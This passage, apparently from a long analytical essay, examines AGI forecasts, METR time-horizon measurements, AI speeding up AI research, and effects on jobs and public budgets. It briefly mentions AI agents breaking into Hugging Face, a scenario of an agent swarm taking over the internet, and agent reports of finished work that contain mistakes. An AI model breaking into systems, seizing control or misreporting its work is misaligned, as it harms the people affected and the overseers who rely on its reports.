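Forecast dates have also tended to move earlier. In Grace and colleagues' surveys, the year by which machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be good enough that a company would rather keep it than all its human programmers. In 2026 his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Careful forecasters should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so a long drift toward earlier dates suggests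 that they keep underestimating AI.

But not all forecasts have moved earlier. By 2023, AI researchers gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks they had forecast in 2016, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, and Amodei has also moved his date for powerful AI later. Sarma and colleagues think the trend toward earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models all show it. But the people behind these forecasts read the same news and look at the same charts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

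The 2022 tournament offers little guidance on whose long-range forecasts to trust. People's accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to how great they thought the dangers by 2100 were. Individual superforecasters and experts also did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did no better than extending the trend.

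### What the forecasts can support

A panel's median deserves more weight than a date from one prominent person, because combining forecasts cancels some individual errors. Even so, the evidence doesn't justify a plan that works only if AGI arrives in a particular year. Nor does it justify ignoring the possibility of AGI, because LEAP's experts put the chance of AGI by 2046 at about one in three, and the panels' forecasts of AI milestones have more often been too late than too early.

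Some decisions need a more precise forecast than others. Suppose a government could spend $500 million now on a system for paying income support quickly, and the system would save $50 billion if AI caused mass unemployment. The system is worth building if the chance of mass unemployment is above 1%, so a minister who puts the chance at 2% and one who puts it at 30% should both build it. Now suppose that moving the main tax burden away from wages early would cost the economy $300 billion and save $1 trillion if mass unemployment occurred. That is worth doing only if the chance is above 30%, and no existing forecast is precise enough to show whether it is.

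Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts much as military planners use scenarios, preparing for an attack on Taiwan, for example, without first agreeing on how likely it is. For larger steps, they suggest choosing in advance which observations should make a government reconsider. Their examples include AI completing weeks-long software projects without human help and AI automating more than half of AI research. A government with such triggers could wait on the tax reform without relying on anyone's predicted date.

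## Whether AI abilities will keep growing quickly

AI is already getting close to completing weeks-long software projects, one of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

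### How METR measures a time horizon

METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. They tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which a model would succeed half the time.

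A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually work several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. An earlier commentary, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a large share of computing budgets, but growth had not clearly slowed by November.

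METR also warns that AI's abilities are getting harder to measure, partly because it is expensive to pay experts to spend days on a task. The task set that METR (2026) adopted in January included 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Models soon became too capable for the set to measure well. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from those.

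METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Even people who follow these numbers for a living have trouble judging the pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra called that guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November the longest horizon was 27 hours, close to the original guess, although the tasks had changed in the meantime.

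### From 27 hours to a year of work

A full-time year of work is about 2,000 hours, 74 times as long as 27 hours. AI would need about 6.2 more doublings to reach that length, which would take 22 months at the recent pace and 43 months at the older one.

Critics think 27 hours is the wrong starting point. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unlike real work because a computer can score them, they don't require coordinating with anyone, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences.

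Data from inside AI companies support him. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests the agents complete half of tasks that take a person somewhere between two and three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and they work more slowly than OpenAI's staff would.

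The gap is wider at higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

The table shows how long AI would take to reach a 2,000-hour task from each starting point, counting from November 2026.

| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
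|---|---|---|
| 27 hours at 50% success (METR's tasks) | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| 2.7 hours at 50% success (roughly OpenAI's research tasks) | 34 months (autumn 2029) | 67 months (mid-2032) |
| 16 minutes at 80% success (Naam's estimate for OpenAI) | 46 months (autumn 2030) | 90 months (spring 2034) |

All six dates fall before 2036. Even if AI starts from 16 minutes, doubling every year and a half would get it there by 2046. So the disagreement about how good AI is today matters less than whether the doubling continues.

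Naam doubts that AI abilities are growing this quickly in real work. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. But OpenAI's figures show rapid growth at lower success rates. In October its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at roughly these rates more than doubled in seven months. Agents' ability to complete harder tasks some of the time may be improving faster than their reliability on easy ones.

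### What the extrapolation leaves out

A model that succeeds half the time is useful only if someone can easily tell its successes from its failures. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row and nobody checks them, the chance that all ten succeed is about one in a thousand. If the model succeeds at each task 80% of the time, the chance is about 11%. METR doesn't report time horizons at 99% success because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

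METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates on its own tasks. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown slowly, which is a reason to doubt that METR's expectation holds for real work.

Much professional work is also hard to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, although the two models named in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's general index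 of AI ability.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI looked for faster progress on four measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR also sees improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the speed of that improvement can't be measured as well.

Physical work isn't on METR's chart at all. A 2,000-hour horizon in software would not tell anyone when a robot could rewire a house.

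### How AI could speed up AI research

The doubling could also get faster if AI did more of the work of AI research. Researchers think of an idea, write code to test it, run the experiment on expensive chips and use the result to decide what to try next. AI already writes much of the code, but recursive self-improvement would require it to take over more of the other steps.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, the best-known scenario of where this might lead. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain develops an AI in March 2027 that programs better than any person, and puts 200,000 copies to work. Research on better algorithms goes only about four times faster, because other parts of the work become bottlenecks. By the end of 2027, AI has taken over the research as well and is far more capable than any person.

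Kokotajlo and his co-authors later moved their dates back, and then he began to bring his forward again. In November he wrote that the "intelligence explosion", a runaway version of this process, would probably be "happening in 2027 after all" (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The dates are for somewhat different milestones, but they have moved by about two years in each direction within 20 months, so the latest one could easily move again.

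Even very capable AI researchers would need computing power for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much this matters. Suppose half of AI's progress comes from larger training runs and half from better methods. To double the overall rate of progress through methods alone, researchers have to improve them three times as fast. If labor and computing matter equally in finding better methods, and computing stays fixed, that takes nine times as much labor (the square of three). Easy ideas also run out sooner when everyone works faster. Cotra roughly concludes that AI has to make researchers about ten times as productive to double a company's progress.

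A METR study, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model after the easy improvements had been made. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. The agents could spend up to $10,000 per attempt to shorten it further. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, shortened it by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people achieve 1% for about $2,500. Newer models might do better, but they would face the same shortage of easy improvements.

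Time and human attention also limit how quickly AI can improve. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that AI systems doing research would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to build better chips. They also think self-improvement could stall if nobody can evaluate the new systems quickly and well enough. OpenAI's staff already have this problem on a small scale. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that an agent reports as finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

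*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI progress could sustain itself without more chips or people only if AI takes over a growing share of research tasks and does them with less and less computing. If AI learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, a company would have to spread the same chips over more work. Efficiency gains alone wouldn't be enough either, because progress would still be limited by how fast people could do the remaining tasks.

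Tadepalli calculates a "return" for each condition, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1. His best estimates are 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are so uncertain that the process sustained itself in only 49% of his simulations. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the real chance of a self-sustaining process on today's chips may be lower.

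### Evidence from inside the companies

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain.

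This was faster than most forecasters had expected. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasters and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the AI forecasters and 8% among the superforecasters.

Outsiders can't check the finding, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Letting evaluators in, as Amodei proposed, helps only to the extent that they can publish what they see. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR had already said it was confident that faster growth in computing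 was not the cause.

Cotra's arithmetic also gives some reason for doubt. If AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, the company's researchers should be about ten times as productive. In informal polls, they put the figure at up to 12 times, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence. At OpenAI, agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain, unless Anthropic's unreleased models are much better or researchers get most of the benefit from working alongside AI.

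A small experiment suggests that newer models speed up research more than older ones. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using an AI model that METR assigned at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But the experiment covered only one task, and it was a task where anyone can see immediately whether a change has worked.

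Figures from OpenAI show that its researchers use AI heavily, but not how much this speeds up their research. Its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involve launching them and 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. Measurable research activity has also increased, but TechRadar points out that this doesn't by itself show faster scientific progress.

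OpenAI has also published evidence about pretraining, an early stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but has fallen greatly since.

The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi thinks this is unlikely, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Loss also doesn't fully measure ability, since models became far more useful between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 through later stages of training. If the recent drop in loss is real, one part of AI development that had nearly stalled is progressing again, whether or not AI is the cause.

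According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that a lack of computing power, data or better algorithms would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment.

Neither Anthropic's figures nor OpenAI's show progress slowing. Rapid improvement in programming and mathematics looks likely to continue for at least another year or two. The evidence is much weaker for later years and for work that is hard to check.

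### If AI stopped improving now

Even if AI gained no new abilities after 2026, it would probably get much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software could cut the computing cost of an AI task by at least a factor of four each year. At a factor of four, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Companies could afford to use today's best systems for ordinary work, and some office workers would lose their jobs as a result.

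If AI abilities stopped growing quickly, mass unemployment would be unlikely, because companies would still need people for work that is hard to check, and people who lost one job would have others to move to. The claims by Korinek and Amodei that AI may displace workers across most mental work at once depend on further growth in its abilities. The gradual-erosion view depends on even more growth, since governments will rely on people's work until machines can do most physical jobs too. That view's claims about culture depend on less growth, because AI can already write and spread ideas on a large scale.

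The normal-technology view would easily hold if AI stopped improving. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to hold even if AI keeps improving, because they think organizations determine how quickly AI changes society. They concede that their view is more likely to fail if AI learns to improve itself, so METR's findings at Anthropic matter more to their argument than the length of any time horizon.

The security risk depends least on further progress in AI. OpenAI's agents were already able to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei's scenario of a swarm taking over the internet requires more capable agents, but criminals could seriously damage a hospital or a water company with much less capable ones.

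## Whether AI will displace enough work to strain incomes and public budgets

Cheaper AI would put some office workers out of work even if its abilities did not improve. The number depends partly on how much employers save by using AI, which also affects how fast the economy grows. Two economists have put these savings into almost the same formula. Daron Acemoglu expects productivity to rise by less than 1% in ten years, while Ali Merali of Yale University expects about 20%.

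### Why one formula gives 1% and 20%

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; first circulated in 2024) relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, if one part of the economy gets slightly cheaper to run, total productivity rises by the percentage saved multiplied by that part's share of all costs. For example, if trucking makes up 2% of costs and gets 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by 0.2%.

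For AI, Acemoglu needs four numbers:

- AI could affect 19.9% of the work in the US economy, a figure based on researchers' ratings of how far language models could speed up each task.
- Automating 23% of that work would pay within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of a system with the wages it would save.
- Where firms do use AI, labor costs fall by 27%, the average from early experiments with call-center staff and office writing.
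- Labor makes up 57% of the cost of the affected work. The rest goes on things like buildings and machines.

Multiplying them gives 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007, or 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu lowers this to about 0.55% because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) keeps the 19.9% and the 57% but replaces the saving with results from a new experiment. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Those with AI earned 81.3% more per minute because pay per task was fixed and they finished sooner. Each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by about 8%.

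Merali assumes that this trend will continue and takes the fifth year as typical of the decade. By then a task would take 66% of the time it takes with today's AI, so a worker with AI would be 175.1% more productive than one without it. Merali also drops the 23%, arguing that running AI costs very little compared with a professional's wages. The result is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or 19.9%.

But 175.1% is a productivity gain, and Hulten's theorem requires a cost saving. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast needs 36.4% of the time, so the saving is 63.6%. The difference hardly matters for small gains, since 14% more output per hour means 12% less time per call, but it matters a great deal for large ones, because no firm can save more than 100% of a cost.

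| | Acemoglu | Merali | Merali, using the cost saving | Merali, using the cost saving and the 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 19.9% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of it worth automating | 23% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Gain on each task | 27% | 175.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Labor's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain in ten years | 0.7% | 19.9% | 7.2% | 1.7% |

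Correcting the saving therefore removes almost two thirds of Merali's estimate, and restoring the 23% removes most of the rest. But Merali is partly right to drop the 23%, because companies often had to build a vision system for one purpose, whereas an office worker can use a chatbot for many tasks at almost no cost. For office work, the right share is probably well above 23% but below 100%, because companies have to pay people to check the results and reorganize the work.

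Hulten's theorem is also reliable only for small changes, because it treats each part's share of costs as fixed. On Merali's figures, the labor that AI could affect starts at 11.3% of all costs (19.9% × 57%). Once that labor is 2.75 times as productive, its share falls to about 4.4%, so a further 10% saving would be worth less than half as much as before. To reach 20%, Merali in effect assumes that the country produces 2.75 times as many reports and data analyses and that customers pay today's price for each one.

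Both estimates could still be too low, because the 19.9% dates from 2023 and AI can now do much more. If AI could affect 40% of work, every result in the table would double. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues explain in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that low growth estimates generally consider only recent models, while high ones assume AGI and self-improving AI.

In Merali's experiment, AI raised earnings by only $0.34 a minute on tasks that required several steps and outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. The participants had only a chatbot with few tools, so today's agents might do better. On analysis and writing, the best models scored above 6 out of 7 by themselves, while people using AI averaged about 4.3, however good their model was. An employer who saw such results might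 decide to have AI do the work alone.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

A hospital that writes its reports ten times faster still needs as many nurses. Economists call tasks like nursing *weak links*, because they limit total output. Michael Kremer made a related argument in his 1993 "O-ring theory", named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI and argued that growth may depend on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Their argument amounts to Amdahl's law applied to the whole economy. Amodei used the same law to explain why a half-automated job can survive.

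Suppose people need all kinds of work in fixed proportions. If AI makes a share *s* of all work *k* times cheaper, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). With Merali's figures (*s* = 11.3% and *k* = 2.75), output rises by about 8%. Even if AI did that work for free, output would rise by only about 13%. To reach Merali's 20%, customers would have to buy much more of the cheaper work in place of other things.

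If AI did half of all work for free, output could at most double. At 90% it could grow tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. Most of the growth would therefore come near the end, when few tasks still hold output back. Ordinary growth in 2032 would be weak evidence about growth in 2042, and it wouldn't show that AI had displaced few people.

Farming shows how much work can disappear without explosive growth. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% are today. Food became much cheaper, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things, which former farm workers made. Weak links helped workers in this case because the remaining tasks needed many people. This may not happen again, because a task can be essential and still need few workers, as flying airliners does.

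The growth estimates assume that displaced people find other work, so a forecast of high growth from this formula does not imply mass unemployment. On Merali's corrected figures, AI would save 12.7% of all working time (19.9% × 63.6%). Output rises because people use that time to produce something else. If they stayed idle instead, the country would produce about as much as it does now, with roughly an eighth fewer workers.

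Acemoglu's figures imply a smaller upheaval. They suggest that 4.6% of work is worth automating (19.9% × 23%), which would be about 7 million American jobs if AI took over all of it. Over ten years, that is about 60,000 jobs a month. The losses would be hard on the people concerned, but the American economy already deals with around 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals a month.

### Young workers in the United States

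The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, a company that handles payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compare employment in each group since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their first finding is that total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed occupations. This gives little support to people alarmed about job losses, though Erik Brynjolfsson also helped organize "We Must Act Now".

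Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% a year earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no comparable gap among experienced workers, and hardly any effect on base pay.

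Total employment can grow despite the gap because the gap affects so few people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs equals at most 0.6% of total employment, which growth among older workers easily outweighs. Workers aged 22 to 25 also offset most of the loss by finding more work in less exposed occupations, so their total employment fell by only 1.9%.

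Firms have mainly hired fewer beginners, without dismissing more of them. So the people affected don't appear in layoff figures, and some may not know that AI was a factor.

It is less clear that AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using a slightly different comparison, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, where the gap is about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the gap unchanged, and adjusting for remote work reduced it only to 15 points. Excluding computer occupations made almost no difference.

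Education matters more, as allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap to about 9 points. Either something else has gone wrong for graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI is affecting them most because it is good at what universities teach. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

Another possible explanation is a simple correction after the pandemic, but that would account for only part of the decline. Exposed occupations grew unusually fast in 2020, so some decline was to be expected. They had returned to their earlier position by November 2022, however, and then kept falling for more than three years.

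The most serious doubt is whether the gap is as large outside ADP's customers. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data, and a gap of zero is within the survey's margin of error. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs, so the 19% is probably too high for the United States as a whole.

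The strongest evidence that AI plays some part comes from how people use it. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly ask Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, with no similar decline where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Interest rates wouldn't produce that pattern, but it is still a correlation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not measured the effect of AI.

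### France and Canada

In October 2026 the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris published a similar result from official hiring records. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. The gap narrowed with age, from 20.8 points in this group to 3.8 points among people over 50. Across all types of contract, hires of young people fell by 22.1% in exposed occupations and rose by 1% in the least exposed, so firms did not simply switch to temporary contracts.

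However, employment can grow even when hiring falls. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that fewer young people also left their permanent jobs, with departures down 23% in exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer posts to fill. Suppose a firm used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 90. If it now hires 72 and loses 69, the 28% fall in hiring hurts young people looking for work, but the firm is still growing slightly.

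The researchers also linked the records to a survey of about 6,000 firms, nearly 600 of which used AI intensively. Hiring of young people had fared worse at those firms than at others, but their total employment had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. Alliancy points out that the survey measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap opened. Firms that were already hiring fewer beginners for other reasons may have been the ones that took up AI. The fall in hiring of young people amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*, in a country with about 30 million workers.

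The pattern in Canada is almost the reverse. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* describes a Statistics Canada study, published in November 2026, of the agency's labor force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. The study compares hiring rates in the six months before ChatGPT appeared with those in the six months before August 2026. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might more easily replace.

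If AI were the main reason young Canadians struggle to find work, hiring should have fallen most in the jobs most exposed to AI. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author, points instead to US tariffs, changes in immigration and the aftereffects of the pandemic. The hiring rate for coding jobs did fall from 2.5% to 1.9%, but this followed a boom in which it had passed 5%.

The Canadian figures are compatible with the American ones, because the Canadian age group includes teenagers in summer jobs, who could hide a change among new graduates, and Canadian firms may use AI differently. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* predicts that effects will appear first in the United States, which has some of the most advanced users of AI and a fairly flexible labor market. Still, the Canadian result is a reason not to attribute every fall in youth hiring to AI. Together, the three studies suggest that AI has probably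 reduced hiring of beginners in some office jobs, by an unknown amount, and has not yet reduced total employment in any of the places they cover.

### What AI has done to productivity so far

If companies were replacing large numbers of people and producing as much as before, output per worker would be rising quickly. GDP growth alone can't show whether this is happening, because companies are also building data centers. Building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it, and that contribution to growth ends when construction does.

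French firms are still far from transforming themselves with AI, according to a Banque de France survey of roughly 7,000 firms (Genre and Parpais, 2026). About two thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, and 31% of those users said it had already made them more productive. Over the next three years, the surveyed firms expected larger productivity gains and a "moderately negative" effect on jobs.

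Displacement by AI may be further along in programming than in other industries. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, finds that employment in computer programming has started to fall over the past two years in France and the United States, while the value the industry produces is rising. Other industries would show the same pattern if AI began to replace people on a large scale, but it can also appear when companies that hired too many people in 2021 learn to manage with fewer.

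The evidence so far fits slow adoption better than rapid displacement. But it covers less than four years, and for most of that time AI was much less capable than it is now.

### From lost wages to lost taxes

In fiscal year 2024 the US federal government raised about $4.9 trillion. Individual income taxes brought in roughly half of it, and payroll taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages, just over a third. About two thirds of the income that Americans report comes from wages. Adding that share of income taxes to payroll taxes puts taxes on work at around two thirds of federal revenue, or $3.3 trillion. States and cities depend more on sales and property taxes, so taxes on work supply closer to half of revenue across all levels of government.

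Germany's tax revenue depends on work about as heavily, with close to 60% coming from it. Social insurance contributions make up nearly 40% of the total, and personal income tax, most of it from wages, makes up more than a quarter. The contributions go directly to pension, health and unemployment insurance, so a fall in employment would reduce those funds' income within weeks.

Suppose US employment falls by 12% and stays at that level, so that about 19 million people lose their jobs. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect a similar percentage fall in labor force participation by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, although they attribute part of it to aging. Assume that the people who lose their jobs earned average wages, that output stays the same because AI does their work, and that each receives $20,000 a year in support.

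| Effect on the federal budget | Calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lost taxes on work | 12% of $3.3 trillion | $400 billion |
| Support for people without work | 19 million × $20,000 | $380 billion |
| Total | | $780 billion |

The federal deficit in 2024 was $1.8 trillion, about 6% of GDP. In this example it would rise to $2.6 trillion, or 9% of GDP, a slightly smaller share than in 2009, after the financial crisis. But in 2009 the government could expect people to return to work and the deficit to shrink. Here it would have to borrow that much every year, and pay interest on it, until Congress raised taxes or cut spending. Germany would lose about 7% of its revenue and would also have to pay more in benefits.

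The amount of lost tax also depends on who loses their job. If the 19 million earned half the average wage, the loss would be less than $200 billion, because people on low pay owe little income tax. If they earned one and a half times the average, it would be more than $600 billion. So far AI seems to affect beginners most, and they pay little tax. A government could lose little tax revenue in the early years and then a great deal once AI displaced experienced accountants and lawyers.

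Social Security, which pays most American pensions, relies mainly on payroll taxes. Its reserves are already due to run out in the early 2030s because the population is aging, and a fall in employment would bring that date forward. Voters would probably blame AI for the whole shortfall, though AI would have caused only part of it.

### New jobs, cheaper goods and taxes on capital

The most hopeful reply is that the 19 million people would find other work. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, points out that in earlier technological revolutions new jobs replaced those that disappeared. If all 19 million found equally productive work, output would rise by about 8%, as in the weak-link calculation. Federal revenue is about 17% of GDP, so the government would gain nearly $400 billion a year instead of losing $400 billion, and would pay no extra benefits.

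The effect on public budgets therefore depends on whether people find new work, and how soon. The young Americans who moved to jobs less exposed to AI are an encouraging sign, but the new jobs may pay less, or AI may become able to do them too. In the early Industrial Revolution, British wages lagged behind output for decades. DG Trésor concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It also warns that some employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

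Lower prices could help people who haven't found new work. In the example, the lost wages come to about $1.4 trillion a year, or 5% of GDP. If AI cost nothing and companies passed on the whole saving, prices would fall by about 5% on average. A family that spends $60,000 a year would save $3,000, which wouldn't replace a lost salary. Lower prices would also reduce many of the government's bills, but not its debts. Companies may also keep the savings instead of cutting prices. The French firms that Genre and Parpais surveyed expected productivity gains over the next three years but no significant fall in their selling prices.

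Governments can tax any savings that companies keep as profit. At the US corporate rate of 21%, $1.4 trillion in extra profits would bring in at most about $300 billion, three quarters of the lost taxes on work. If companies spent half of the money on electricity and imported chips, the tax would raise about $150 billion, and companies often pay less than the official rate because of deductions and profits they book abroad. Savings that companies pass on to customers can't also be taxed as profit.

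Congress could make up the rest by raising taxes on capital. O'Neill and colleagues favor a wealth tax and a universal basic income if AGI causes mass unemployment, partly because companies need customers who can afford what AI produces. But revenue from capital is less steady than revenue from wages. After the technology stock boom ended in 2000, federal revenue from capital gains fell by more than half within two years. A government that depended on AI companies' share prices to pay pensions would need large reserves.

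If employment fell by 12% and taxes on capital made up the lost revenue, work would supply about 59% of federal revenue instead of 67%. Most of the tax system would stay in place, so this would count as strain on the scale used here. Employment would have to fall by about a quarter before taxes on work brought in less than half of what the government raises now. Most of the tax burden would then have to shift to sources other than work, which would count as restructuring even if Congress managed it without a crisis. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists saw roughly a 14% chance of a fall that large by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly.

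Income support might need new rules sooner than the tax system does. Most American states pay unemployment insurance for no more than 26 weeks, because the program is designed for people who will soon be working again. If 19 million people had no job to go to, Congress would have to create lasting support for them, or many would have no income after six months.

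## Whether AI will weaken elections, shared facts and checks on power

Elected governments would have to enact new taxes and lasting income support, so it matters whether AI also damages elections. AI could persuade voters, make them unsure what is real, or let a few people take power without anyone else's help. Researchers have measured AI's persuasive effect in large experiments, though not in a real campaign. They have found plenty of AI-made political material but little sign that it changes votes. The danger of a few people taking power this way depends mostly on abilities that AI doesn't have yet.

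### What a conversation with AI does to opinions

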